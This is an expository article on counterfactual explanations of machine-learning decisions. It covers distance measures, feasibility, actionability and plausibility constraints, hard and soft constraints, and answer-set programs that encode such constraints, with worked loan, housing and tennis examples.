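# Domain knowledge and semantic constraints in counterfactual explanations of machine-learning decisions

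## Counterfactual explanations and why the nearest one can be impossible

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The bank could explain the refusal by describing how the software works, which may involve millions of numerical settings. Or it could tell the applicant that the software would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation because it names a change to the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision.

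Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which proposed counterfactuals as a general way to explain automated decisions. At the time, lawyers were debating whether European data protection law gave people a right to an explanation. The paper argued that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result, and that none of these aims requires access to the software's inner workings. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, credits David Martens and Foster Provost with first using the technique, in 2013, to find words whose removal would change how a program classified a website.

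A counterfactual is the result of a search through possible changes to the data. Unless the search includes some knowledge of how the world works, it may return a description of a person who cannot exist or a change nobody can make. Researchers therefore add background rules, called constraints, to rule out such results.

### Records, classifiers and the basic search

A decision program takes as input a record, which is a list of feature values describing one person or thing, such as an applicant's income, age and number of existing loans. The feature space is the set of all combinations of feature values that can be written down, whether or not they can occur. A classifier is a function that assigns a label, such as "approve" or "refuse", to a record. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines it as assigning a label to every record in the feature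 space, including combinations that never occur.

An intervention is a set of changes to a record's feature values. If the classifier labels the altered record differently, that record is a counterfactual. Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, illustrates these definitions with three yes/no features, which produce a feature space of eight records. The classifier gives the record (0, 1, 1) the unwanted label and gives three others, (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), the opposite label. All three are counterfactuals, but (0, 0, 1) differs from the original in only one feature, while the other two differ in two.

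Most methods look for the counterfactual nearest to the original record, on the grounds that a small change is easier to understand and says more about the case at hand. Some authors even reserve the word "counterfactual" for the nearest one. If *x* is the original record, *x′* an altered one, *f* the classifier and *d* a measure of distance, the basic search is:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

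Wachter and colleagues combined the two requirements in one formula. For a classifier that produces a numerical score, they looked for the *x′* that minimises λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*), where *y′* is the desired score and λ sets the penalty for missing it. They raised λ step by step until the score was close enough to the target. Because this search can stop at a solution that is only locally best, they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. Russell later objected that the score only comes close enough to the target when λ is very large, which makes the calculation unstable. His method keeps the change of label as a separate condition, as in the formula above.

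### Two ways to measure distance

The simplest measure of distance is the number of features changed, which puts (0, 0, 1) at distance 1 from Bertossi's original record and the other two counterfactuals at distance 2. Counting works well for categories such as a neighbourhood or a type of employment, but it is too crude for numbers, because a pay rise of £100 counts the same as one of £100,000.

For numerical features, Wachter and colleagues suggested adding up the sizes of the changes after dividing each one by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). To obtain the MAD, one finds the median value of the feature, works out how far each record lies from that median, and takes the median of those distances. Like the standard deviation, the MAD describes how widely a feature varies, but a few extreme records affect it less. The distance is then:

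*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features *k*. A change of a given size therefore costs little in a feature that varies a lot. This kind of sum also tends to favour solutions that leave most features alone, which keeps explanations short.

Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, work through a case from New York housing data, in which a classifier predicts whether a property is worth more than $1 million. The original record is a Manhattan condo with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet. They compare it with a house that has five bedrooms, six bathrooms and 4,357 square feet, using MADs of 1, 1 and 608.5:

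|1 − 5|/1 + |1 − 6|/1 + |679 − 4,357|/608.5 = 4 + 5 + 6.04 = 15.04

The two properties also differ in type and neighbourhood. A common convention adds 1 for each changed category, which brings the total to 17.04. Enlarging the condo to 1,750 square feet and changing nothing else gives a distance of 1,071/608.5, or about 1.76. If each change pushed the predicted price over $1 million, the search would return the larger condo.

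The scaled measure normally can't be computed for yes/no features, because more than half of the records share the same value and the measure would have to divide by a MAD of zero. In these cases, Russell replaces the MAD with the standard deviation multiplied by about 1.48, which puts yes/no features on a scale comparable with the rest.

### How the search leaves the possible

Wachter and colleagues got impossible records in their first experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features: grade-point average before law school (GPA), score on the entrance exam (LSAT), and race, recorded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. They asked what would have to be different for the network to predict an average grade. The table shows the answers for two students.

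| Search method | Student A: GPA, LSAT, race | Student B: GPA, LSAT, race |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 |
| Squared changes, no scaling | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 |
| Squared changes, race forced to 0 or 1 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 |
| Changes divided by MAD | 3.7, 33.5, 0.0 | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 |
| Changes divided by MAD, race forced to 0 or 1 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

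Without scaling, the search gave the students meaningless values for race. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search produced GPAs of −1.6 and 8.4, because the unscaled measure ignored that GPA covers a much narrower range than exam scores. Dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD) removed the absurd GPAs, but Student B's race still came out as 0.1 until the researchers fixed its value by hand. A better distance measure helps, but it doesn't specify which values are possible.

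Limits on each feature would catch all of these errors, but impossible combinations of values are harder to exclude. The distance is a sum with one term per feature, so the distance added by changing one feature never depends on the rest of the record, and the search may combine any value of one feature with any value of another. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (Bertossi, 2021) gives the example of a record with "yes" for both Married and YoungerThan5. Suppose a classifier refuses the record of an unmarried four-year-old and would accept it if Married were "yes". That counterfactual changes only one feature, so no other counterfactual can be nearer when distance is the number of features changed.

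Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method naively assumes that features are independent, and they defended this on two grounds. First, people may use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes, and it is sensible to treat mistakes in different entries as independent. Second, an accurate model of how, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies affect one another is difficult to build and to explain to the public. The first argument is reasonable for checking data, but it offers little to an applicant who wants to know what to do next, and helping such an applicant is one of the three aims they set for explanations. They also saw some need for realism, and suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career.

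Impossible records can also arise from the way software stores categories. Many classifiers accept only numbers, so developers commonly use one-hot encoding. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) explains that this encoding turns a feature with several categories into several 0/1 columns, exactly one of which must equal 1. Marital status might become three columns for single, married and divorced. A search that treats the columns as separate features can set two of them to 1, or none. Russell calls the results "nonsense states" because they correspond to nothing in the original data. The same error can occur when developers divide a number into ranges. Bertossi describes a change that would put a credit-risk estimate both between 64 and 71 and between 76 and 81.

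Special codes cause a related problem. In a credit dataset that Russell examined, one column normally holds the number of months since an applicant's most recent delinquency, but −7 means the condition was not met and −8 means there was no usable information. A simple numerical distance treats a move from −7 to −8, which replaces one kind of missing answer with another, as the same size as a move from 7 to 8, which adds a month.

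### Why impossible records still receive labels

Developers train a classifier on a finite set of labelled records, but the resulting function assigns a label to every combination of feature values. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each feature value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose "employed" has a weight of 3, "retired" has a weight of 2, and approval requires a total above 4. Neither status is enough by itself, but with both set to 1 the total is 5 and the classifier approves the loan. The training data contained no such applicant, so the label for this combination was never tested. A counterfactual that sets both features to 1 is correct about the classifier but describes an impossible applicant.

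Wachter and colleagues noticed a parallel with image recognition, where changes that people can barely see may cause a program to put a picture in an entirely different class. Informally, this seems to happen because the changed pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images. The researchers concluded that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original.

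### The feasible set

The usual remedy is to restrict the search. A constraint is a background rule that excludes some records or some changes, and a hard constraint is one that may never be broken. The feasible set consists of the altered records that satisfy every hard constraint in force. The search then becomes:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) and *x′* in the feasible set

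Some constraints limit which records can exist, and others limit which changes a given person can make, so two applicants may have different feasible sets. For example, a record with an age of 30 is ordinary, but it is outside the feasible set of a 40-year-old if age cannot decrease. *FCx* (2026) illustrates this rule with loan applications. Asael and colleagues use both kinds of constraint. They require certain features to keep their original values, and adding the altered record to the existing data must not violate any of the rules that the data obey.

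Restricting the search can leave a feasible set that contains no counterfactual. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an invented lender that uses two yes/no features to predict who will repay.

| Applied before? | Aged 60 or over? | Repaid | Did not repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Approve |
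| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Refuse |

These decisions are the most accurate ones possible with the two features, since each follows the majority in its row. For the 42 people in the last row, the unrestricted search finds a counterfactual one change away, in which they are either under 60 or first-time applicants. But people cannot get younger or undo an earlier application, so both features can only move from "no" to "yes". For this group both are already "yes", so their feasible set contains only their original record, which the lender refuses.

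In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) call a prediction fixed when no action available to the person leads to the desired label. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) points out that even simple linear classifiers may leave some people without any change that would help them. Lawless and colleagues cite a real case, a model for allocating donor livers in the United Kingdom that prevented all young patients from receiving a transplant, no matter how ill they were. In other settings a fixed prediction is desirable. Kothari and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where malicious users should not be able to escape detection by adjusting their features.

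A failed search does not by itself prove that no feasible counterfactual exists, because many search methods examine only some of the candidates. Kothari and colleagues therefore distinguish three outcomes: the method finds a feasible counterfactual, proves that there is none, or reaches no conclusion. When the features take a limited number of values, a program can prove that there is none by listing every record the person could reach and checking the classifier's label for each.

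Such a proof also depends on which constraints are included. If the rules that apply to everyone leave no counterfactual, adding an individual's own limits cannot create one. But a counterfactual that satisfies all the general rules may still be impossible for a particular applicant.

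## Kinds of constraint: what can exist, what may change and what is likely

Researchers who restrict the search often call the counterfactuals they want "feasible" or "realistic", but they use these words for at least four different requirements. In the table, *x* and *x′* are again the original and altered records, *D* is a database of other records, and *p* is the estimated density, meaning how many similar records the data contain.

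| Requirement | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static constraint | *S*(*x′*) is true | Nobody under 17 holds a doctorate |
| Transition constraint | *T*(*x*, *x′*) is true | Birthplace stays the same and age does not fall |
| Cross-record constraint | *R*(*t*, *x′*) is true for every other record *t* in *D* | No two students share an ID number |
| Plausibility | *p*(*x′*) ≥ τ | The data contain enough similar records to reach a threshold τ |

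### What each requirement compares

A static constraint can be checked using only the altered record. The doctorate rule comes from Asael and colleagues, who also limit the number of bedrooms in a Manhattan home. They set the limit at nine in one example and four in another, so it is clearly a summary of some data. A new home could exceed that limit, whereas a doctorate at 16 is much harder to imagine.

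A transition constraint compares the altered record *x′* with the original *x*. An immutable feature *j* must keep its value, so *x′*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ. A one-directional feature may only rise or only fall. Age, for example, can only rise, so *x′*ⱼ ≥ *x*ⱼ. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026) use both forms to build the feasible set in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, along with known causal constraints, in which changing one feature changes another.

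In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) separate rules about a single record, such as "men cannot be pregnant", from rules about which records can exist together, such as the one about ID numbers. Asael and colleagues apply a cross-record constraint to New York housing: if one property has more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type, it may not have less floor space. Their sample includes a Brooklyn condo with three bedrooms, two bathrooms and only 704 square feet. A condo with one bedroom and one bathroom therefore cannot exceed 704 square feet, which rules out enlarging the Manhattan condo to 1,750 square feet. Without the Brooklyn condo, the limit would be 1,400 square feet, so whether an altered record is allowed can depend on which other records are in the database.

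Asael and colleagues check the altered record as an addition to the existing data. This would break a rule that ID numbers must be unique, because the altered record would have the same student's number as the original. Such a rule only makes sense if the altered record replaces the original.

Plausibility is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a threshold, and researchers also disagree about what to measure. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, count an altered record as plausible if its density is at least that of the original, so the threshold is lower for people with unusual records. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. The network is trained on real records and tends to reconstruct unusual ones badly, so a large difference between a record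 and its reconstruction suggests that the record is implausible.

### Meeting one requirement and failing another

A record can be consistent but unreachable from the original one. One of the counterfactuals that Asael and colleagues present for the Manhattan condo keeps its single bedroom but has three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet. It satisfies every rule they impose, yet the owner of a 679-square-foot condo can hardly more than double its floor space. They held the neighbourhood fixed, but only to examine the effect of the other features. A transition constraint may therefore reflect the question someone is asking, as well as what a person can do.

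A record can also be reachable but rare. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) gives the example of a 22-year-old without a college degree whom a bank has refused credit. One method suggests cutting credit card debt from 5,000 to 3,500 and raising savings from 200 to 600. Another suggests raising monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and reducing the number of loans elsewhere from five to two. The second breaks no rule, but it would move the applicant from the 40th to the 95th percentile of income, and few people of that age and education earn so much.

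Every value in a record can be typical while the record as a whole is contradictory. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are men and a tenth of all patients are pregnant. A model that multiplied the two frequencies would estimate that 5% of patients are pregnant men. A model of how the features occur together would do better, but it could still miss a sharp boundary, because many density estimators spread each record's influence over nearby values. If the law forbids lending to anyone under 18 and a lender has thousands of 18-year-old customers, such an estimator would still assign a high density to a 17-year-old borrower.

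### Density-based methods: FACE and C-CHVAE

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argued in *FACE* that a counterfactual should resemble common records and be reachable through a chain of common records. In their example, a lender tells a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double their salary, which may be hard without first acquiring new skills.

FACE treats the training records as points on a map and connects those that lie close together. The cost of each connection depends on its length and on the density at its midpoint:

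cost = −log *p*(midpoint) × distance

If densities run from 0 to 1, FACE gives a step through a region of density 0.01 about 6.6 times the weight of an equally long step through a region of density 0.5. The user sets a minimum density for the destination and a minimum confidence for the classifier's new label. The program then finds the path with the lowest total weight from the original record to any record that meets both minimums. Every destination is a record from the data, so FACE never proposes an invented combination of values.

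*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on FACE, describes the link between such a path and what a person can do as a hypothesis. There is good reason to doubt it, because a connection has the same midpoint and length in both directions. The path from a 40-year-old's record to a 30-year-old's therefore has the same total weight as the path back, so density alone can't express a rule such as "age may not fall". Poyiadzi and colleagues handle such rules with a separate function that deletes forbidden connections, and they call knowledge of these rules essential for a useful counterfactual. An applicant can have further connections deleted, such as those that would involve a divorce.

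Pawelczyk and colleagues took a different approach with a method called C-CHVAE. They divide the features into immutable ones, such as age and education, and free ones. They then train an autoencoder to compress the free features into a short list of numbers, *z*, and to rebuild them with the help of the immutable features. To explain a refusal, the program makes small changes δ to *z*, rebuilds a record from each result and checks the classifier's label:

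minimise ‖δ‖ subject to *f*(*g*(*z* + δ), *x*ᵖ) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *g* is the part of the network that rebuilds the free features, and *x*ᵖ are the immutable features, which the program copies unchanged. The network has learned to produce records that resemble those of people with the same immutable features, so the results tend to be typical of that group. Some may still be atypical, because the search doesn't check them against a density threshold.

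*FCx* reports a test of FACE and C-CHVAE on Folktables, a large collection of US census records. The test counted no outliers among either method's counterfactuals, but only 4.07% of FACE's and 27.11% of C-CHVAE's satisfied the rule that age may not fall. The outlier count is weak evidence for C-CHVAE because it compares the counterfactuals with one another instead of with the training records. FACE can enforce an age rule by deleting connections, and C-CHVAE can do so by treating age as immutable. The low scores suggest that the test used neither option. If so, they show what happens when a method relies on density alone.

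### Actionability and its hard cases

Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu gave transition constraints a precise form in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable features. Each person with record *x* has a set *A*(*x*) of feasible actions, where an action *a* lists the amount by which each feature changes. The restricted search then becomes a search for the cheapest feasible action:

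minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* in *A*(*x*)

A feature is immutable if it may not change for anyone, and "conditionally immutable" if it may not change for some people. For instance, people without a doctorate may gain one, but those who have one cannot lose it. The set of permitted changes also excludes any that would produce a meaningless value, such as half a credit card.

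Whether everyone has a route to approval also depends on the limits set for each feature. The authors show that if no feature has a limit, a linear classifier with one actionable feature gives everyone a route, because a large enough change in that feature can outweigh all the others. If every feature has a limit and at least one is immutable, some people may have no route. The authors recommend loose limits, so that an overly strict rule doesn't make approval look impossible. An extreme change, such as raising income from $50,000 to $1 million, then remains an option but gets a very high value from the cost function.

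Age is difficult to constrain because it changes only with time. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* treats it as immutable, while Poyiadzi and colleagues let it increase. If age is treated as immutable, a proof that no counterfactual exists applies only to the person's present age. If age may increase, the search may return a counterfactual in which the lender approves a 40-year-old applicant at 45. That may be useful to know, but it isn't an action, and the applicant's other features are unlikely to stay the same for five years.

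Earning a degree also takes time, and *FCx* includes a rule that age must rise whenever education does. Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, keep age fixed but let education move by one level, so every degree their program suggests would break the *FCx* rule. A statement such as "with a master's degree at your present age, you would have been approved" can describe the classifier accurately, but as advice it leaves out the years of study.

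The education rules in PACE also allow movement in both directions, but only one level at a time. The program can suggest that someone with a doctorate drop to professional school, the level below in its list. It cannot suggest a doctorate to someone with a master's degree, because professional school lies between the two. A rule allowing only upward moves would prevent the loss of a degree, and a longer permitted step would allow the move from a master's degree to a doctorate.

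Career changes are harder to describe with a list. PACE permits only certain changes of occupation, and members of the armed forces may move only into protective services, such as policing. This rule excludes a soldier who becomes a manager, which is unusual but does happen. A density estimate might allow the change, since managers of the same age and education may be common. Density measures how common the resulting record is, without considering how people came to have it. If the new record were rare, a high threshold would exclude it even though some people had made the change.

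The last hard case is a feature that some people can change and others cannot. Because *A*(*x*) depends on the record, two applicants with identical records have the same set of possible actions, even if one could work more hours and the other cannot because they care full-time for a relative. Budde and colleagues therefore define a set *F*ᵤ for each person, which is a subset of the actions *F* that are possible in general. They propose asking people beforehand which features they cannot change and how difficult it would be to change the others.

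A counterfactual method may hold a feature fixed for ethical reasons, even if people can change it. People can marry or divorce, but *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* lists marital status among the features that should not count as actionable. *RealAC* (2025) likewise requires suggested changes to be both ethical and feasible.

### Hard and soft constraints

Any of the four requirements can be hard or soft. Whereas a hard constraint removes forbidden records from the search, a soft one leaves them in and adds a penalty:

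minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) + μ × *v*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *v* measures how badly the altered record breaks the rule, and μ is the weight given to that violation. Suppose the nearest counterfactual lies at distance 1 but makes the applicant two years younger, while the nearest one that keeps their age lies at distance 3. With a penalty of 0.5 per year, the totals are 2 and 3, so the search makes the applicant younger. With a penalty of 1.5, the totals are 4 and 3, so the search keeps the applicant's age. But if the nearest permitted counterfactual lay at distance 10, as it might for another applicant, the same penalty would fail. A very large penalty works only if a permitted counterfactual exists and the search finds the true minimum. If none exists, a search with a hard constraint can report that, while a search with a penalty may return an impossible record, however large the penalty.

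*FCx* calls its age rule "hard", but the rule can still be broken because it is enforced through a penalty while training the neural network that produces counterfactuals. On Adult, a set of US census records that researchers often use to test income predictions, 74.91% of its counterfactuals obeyed the rule. For a version trained on the combined rule about age and education, the figure was 82.92%. In contrast, *FCx* guarantees that immutable features such as race stay the same by copying their original values into the finished record.

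Other methods enforce rules during the search. *ElliCE* (2026) blocks changes to immutable features and, if a value leaves its permitted range, moves it back inside. A feature that can change in only one direction is a special case, since the permitted range for a 40-year-old's age starts at 40.

Sabu and colleagues combine hard and soft constraints in one method. They begin with a probability distribution over records that have the desired label and multiply each record's probability by exp(−*G*), where *G* grows with the number and size of the changes. If two records were equally likely at first, one with *G* = 3 becomes about 7.4 times less likely than one with *G* = 1, but its probability never reaches zero. For immutable and one-directional features, they set the probability of every forbidden record to zero. Causal rules may involve several features at once and are harder to build into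 the distribution, so the program samples records and discards those that break a rule.

Hard constraints also have a drawback, which Budde and colleagues measured on partly artificial loan data. They compared a method that treats plausibility as a hard constraint with one that uses a penalty, and varied how many of four features each person could change. "Success" in the table is the share of people for whom the method found a change that reversed the decision.

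| Features the person can change | Hard: success | Hard: plausible | Soft: success | Soft: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 100% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

As people's options narrowed, the method with the hard constraint more often found no counterfactual, while the other method suggested implausible records more often. The methods also differ in other ways. For example, the one with the hard constraint had the exact equations behind the data, while the other approximated them with a neural network. But removing the plausibility requirement from the method with the hard constraint made it succeed more often, so the constraint explains at least part of the gap in success rates.

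### Competing terms

The vocabulary remains unsettled in recent reviews. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list seven properties that researchers want in a counterfactual besides a small change and a new label, and note that the formal definitions vary widely. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) used "plausible" for explanations that change only the features that may change, a requirement that most later papers call actionability.

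| Source | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sokol and colleagues | Feasible | A path through existing data connects the two records |
| Sabu and colleagues | Feasible | The record obeys the immutable, one-directional and causal constraints, whether or not it is plausible |
| Budde and colleagues | Feasible | The action is one that people can realistically carry out |
| Amgoud and Cooper | Feasible | The explanation consists only of values from the original record |
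| Sokol and colleagues | Plausible | The record resembles real data |
| Iakovets and colleagues | Plausible | The record obeys all the listed rules |

These differences affect how to read published scores. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes one measure of actionability as the share of counterfactuals that satisfy all the stated constraints. The review's DFKI website gives immutable features and value boundaries as examples of constraints, so a single score may combine transition constraints with static ones. The score also depends on how many constraints the researchers specified, and a method can score 100% against a short list.

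Iakovets and colleagues acknowledge that their program scores 100% for plausibility by design, because it considers only records that obey its rules. They therefore also measured the distance from each counterfactual to the five nearest training records. This distance averaged 0.354 for their program and 0.944 for a search without the rules, so in this test the rules also led to records more typical of the data.

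## Writing constraints as answer-set programs

PACE, whose suggestions obey its rules by design, applies those rules with answer-set programming. In this style, the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a general-purpose solver finds the solutions. Adding a constraint often takes only one more line, whereas in an ordinary search program it may require changing the search. *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) specifies counterfactuals this way, and Bertossi's later papers add more constraints, queries and scores.

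### Rules, negation and stable models

An answer-set program consists of facts and rules. This one has one fact and two rules:

```
applicant(ann).
approve(X) :- applicant(X), not refuse(X).
refuse(X)  :- applicant(X), not approve(X).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `X` can stand for anyone. The second line approves Ann if she is an applicant and the program gives no grounds for refusing her. So `not` means that the program gives no grounds for a statement, which is weaker than proving it false.

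The solutions of such a program are its stable models. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz devised the test for them. Given a candidate set of statements, the test deletes every rule that contains "not A" for any A in the candidate, then deletes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The candidate is a stable model if it satisfies the rules that are left and no smaller subset of it does. The table applies the test to the program above.

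| Candidate | What remains of the two rules | Smallest set that satisfies the remainder | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant, approve | Approve if applicant | Applicant, approve | Yes |
| Applicant, refuse | Refuse if applicant | Applicant, refuse | Yes |
| Applicant | Both, without "not" | Applicant, approve, refuse | No |
| Applicant, approve, refuse | Neither | Applicant | No |

The program has two stable models, one for each decision. A single rule with "or", written `v`, gives the same result:

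```
approve(X) v refuse(X) :- applicant(X).
```

This rule requires at least one of the two decisions. A stable model contains nothing unnecessary, so it will not contain both unless another rule forces it to.

A hard constraint is a rule with nothing before the `:-` symbol. For example, `:- approve(X), under18(X).` discards every model in which someone under 18 is approved. If the program also contains the fact `under18(ann)`, only the model in which Ann is refused remains. Most solvers list complete models, but goal-directed systems such as s(CASP) work backwards from a query.

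### Running a program on a decision tree

Bertossi's counterfactual intervention programs start with the original record and change one feature at a time until the classifier's label changes. He illustrates them with a decision tree for whether to play tennis, based on an example in a textbook by Tom Mitchell. On sunny days, the tree's output is "yes" if humidity is normal and "no" if it is high. On rainy days, it is "yes" if the wind is weak and "no" if it is strong. On overcast days, it is always "yes".

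The original record is (sunny, normal, weak), for which the answer is "yes". The program lists the possible values of each feature and includes the original record as a fact. The rules below use plainer names than Bertossi's and omit some details.

```
record(sunny, normal, weak, original).

record(O, H, W, current) :- record(O, H, W, original).
record(O, H, W, current) :- record(O, H, W, changed).
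```

The last word in each record is a tag. The two rules give the tag "current" to the original record and to every record that results from a change, so the program can classify these records and change them further.

A programmer can supply the classifier by listing every record's label as a fact, writing a decision tree as a few rules, or having the solver call an outside program. Bertossi tried the last option with a classifier written in Python. This option lets the method work even when nobody can inspect the classifier.

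The next rule makes the changes:

```
record(O2, H, W, changed) v record(O, H2, W, changed)
                          v record(O, H, W2, changed) :-
    record(O, H, W, current), label(O, H, W, yes),
    new_outlook(O, H, W, O2), new_humidity(O, H, W, H2),
    new_wind(O, H, W, W2).
```

If a current record still has the label "yes", the model must contain a record with a new outlook, a new humidity or a new wind. Outlook has two possible values besides "sunny", and separate rules for `new_outlook` choose one of them, using "not" in the same way as the rules for approving and refusing Ann.

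The remaining rules end the search and collect the result:

```
record(O, H, W, final) :- record(O, H, W, changed), label(O, H, W, no).
:- record(O, H, W, changed), record(O, H, W, original).
explains(humidity, H) :- record(O, H, W, original),
                         record(O2, H2, W2, final), H != H2.
```

The first line tags a record as "final" when its label has changed to "no", and the change rule no longer applies to it. The second line prevents the program from returning to the original record. The third adds the original humidity to the explanation if it differs (`!=`) from the final humidity. Outlook and wind have similar rules. A further constraint discards any model without a final record.

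In one stable model, the program changes humidity to high and reaches (sunny, high, weak). The tree now returns "no", so the program stops after one change. In another, the program first changes the outlook to rain. The tree still returns "yes" for (rain, normal, weak), so the program makes a second change and reaches (rain, normal, strong), for which the tree returns "no".

Bertossi reports these two counterfactuals. The tree also classifies (sunny, high, strong) and (rain, high, strong) as "no", but each is one of the reported counterfactuals with an unnecessary extra change. Under the rules as printed, the program should also return (sunny, high, strong), by changing the wind before the humidity.

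### Adding constraints and asking questions

Suppose it never rains in a strong wind in the region where the players live. One line expresses this:

```
:- record(rain, H, strong, current).
```

This constraint discards the model that ends in (rain, normal, strong). Bertossi reports that only the model ending in (sunny, high, weak) remains. In an example about a job applicant called Mary, he uses the same kind of constraint to forbid records in which someone over 80 is fit to lift heavy weights.

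Soft constraints are called weak constraints in this language and are written `:~`. To find the counterfactuals with the fewest changes, Bertossi adds one for each feature:

```
:~ record(O, H, W, original), record(O2, H2, W2, final), H != H2.
```

A model breaks this constraint if it changes humidity. The solver counts the broken weak constraints in each model and keeps the models with the fewest. The model that changes only humidity breaks one, and the model that changes outlook and wind breaks two, so the solver keeps the first. It considers only models that satisfy all the hard constraints, so it rejects an impossible record even if that record needs few changes.

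Transition constraints can use the tags "original" and "current". In simplified form, the ban on falling age is:

```
:- age(A, original), age(A2, current), A2 < A.
```

Bertossi also shows how to compile this ban into the change rule by requiring the new age to be higher than the old one. The program then never produces models in which the applicant is younger, so it doesn't have to discard them.

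As printed, the change rule in the compiled version must find a new value for every feature before it can change any. If the applicant is already in the highest age group, no higher age is available, so the rule cannot change their income either. The program would find no counterfactual for this applicant, even if a small pay rise would be enough to change the decision.

Queries can also cover all of the program's stable models together. A "brave" query returns whatever is true in at least one stable model, and a "cautious" query returns whatever is true in all of them. *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification* (Bertossi and Reyes, 2021) demonstrates both with a second tennis classifier, a naive Bayes model that also considers temperature and was learned from records of 14 days. For each answer, the classifier multiplies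 the answer's overall frequency by the frequency of each feature value on days with that answer, then chooses the answer with the larger product.

For a rainy day with high temperature, normal humidity and weak wind, the products are about 0.021 for "yes" and 0.005 for "no". The program lists ten counterfactuals. A cautious query for an unchanged wind returns nothing, so at least one of the ten changes the wind. The brave version returns the four that keep the wind unchanged. Another brave query shows that counterfactuals with a different outlook make two, three or four changes in total.

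Bertossi (2021), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals and Explanations*, proposes using cautious queries to find features that must change whatever else happens. An applicant might want to know this before choosing among several suggestions. He also points out that one program could contain two classifiers and compare their counterfactuals.

### How intermediate records can hide solutions

The ban on rain with strong wind applies to every current record, including those the program passes through on its way to a counterfactual. Such a constraint can therefore exclude unacceptable records and also prevent the program from reaching an acceptable one.

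The credit-risk estimate in Bertossi's example has five ranges: below 64, 64 to 71, 71 to 76, 76 to 81, and 81 or more. One-hot encoding gives each range its own column, so an estimate of 65 becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and an estimate of 78 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). If the program treats the columns as five features, it needs two steps to make this single change in the estimate.

| First step | Intermediate record | What is wrong with it |
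|---|---|---|
| Set the fourth column to 1 | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | The estimate is in two ranges |
| Set the second column to 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | The estimate is in no range |

If every current record must contain exactly one 1, the constraint blocks both routes to (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), so the solver never finds that record even though it is valid. Bertossi's example forbids only records with a 1 in both the second and the fourth column, which leaves the route through (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) open. But if the classifier gives that intermediate record the new label, the program stops there and returns an estimate that belongs to no range.

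Applying the constraint only to final records helps. Bertossi suggests something similar, a rule that marks a final record as actionable if it meets extra conditions. This approach still fails if the classifier gives both impossible intermediate records the new label. The program then stops at each of them, the constraint discards them both, and the applicant doesn't learn about the possible record that would have come after them.

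The encoding also affects how changes are counted. Moving a value to another range changes two columns, so the weak constraints count it as two changes, while changing an ordinary yes/no feature counts as one.

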